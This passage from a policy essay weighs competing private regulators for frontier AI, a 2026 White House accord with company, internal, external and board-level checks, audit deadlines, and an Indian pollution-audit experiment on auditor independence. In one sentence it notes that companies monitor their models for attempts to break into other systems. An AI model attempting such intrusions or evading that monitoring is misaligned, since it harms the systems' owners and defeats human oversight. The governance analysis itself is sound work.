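A government could also license several private regulators and let developers choose among them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe a system in which the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better ways to achieve those results, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes making participation voluntary and giving developers that take part protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

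Competition between private regulators avoids dependence on one organisation's methods, which is useful while nobody knows how best to test a model. But it also tempts regulators to certify dangerous models to keep clients. Suppose a regulator has four clients, each paying it $10 million a year, and one of them has a dangerous model. If the regulator refuses to certify the model, the client moves to a competitor and the regulator keeps $30 million. If it certifies the model, it keeps all $40 million unless the government finds out and takes away its licence. The regulator therefore earns more on average by certifying the model whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four.

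A regulator that has a single client and thinks only of this year's income gains by giving in to that client unless discovery is certain. With ten clients it would have more to lose, so a one-in-ten chance of discovery would be enough to remove the temptation. There are so few frontier developers that several competing regulators would have one or two clients each, which makes the system a poor fit for the most dangerous models unless the government checks the regulators closely. It might work better for the thousands of companies that build products on top of those models.

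A single body like FINRA has no competitors, so it can refuse a member a certificate with less risk of losing that member. But it also means that no other body is trying a different test.

### The White House accord

The White House chose to leave each company to organise its own oversight. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure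 that problems get fixed.

The accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* found that the four promises went little further than what frontier developers had already said they would do. It suggested that the companies' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices might matter more. The companies could use those meetings to do some of the Authority's work, and the meetings would include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed a new regulator.

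On 3 December officials and the signatories set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. These commitments are useful because outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, although the quality of the auditor is much harder to judge.

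The accord's weakest point is that each company hires its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of the measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to cut their pollution. Auditors hired by AI companies have the same incentive to please their clients, but the size of the effect may not carry over to AI, because pollution is easier to measure than the safety of a model and the state regulator could punish the plants.

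The six signatories could copy the Gujarat arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting an independent trustee assign the auditors. The planned Authority could be the trustee, since its reported functions already include certifying auditors. But the companies are due to hire their first auditors before the Authority is likely to have certified any, so they will choose them without a shared standard of competence.

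Law may eventually replace some of these promises. Bills in Congress would require independent audits and incident reports, but none has passed, according to Tam in *United States*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The accord states that turning its steps into law may make sense, and a federal task force created on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities after 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A statute could make membership of the Authority compulsory and place it under a public supervisor, or it could give the compulsory powers to an agency and leave the Authority to write technical standards.
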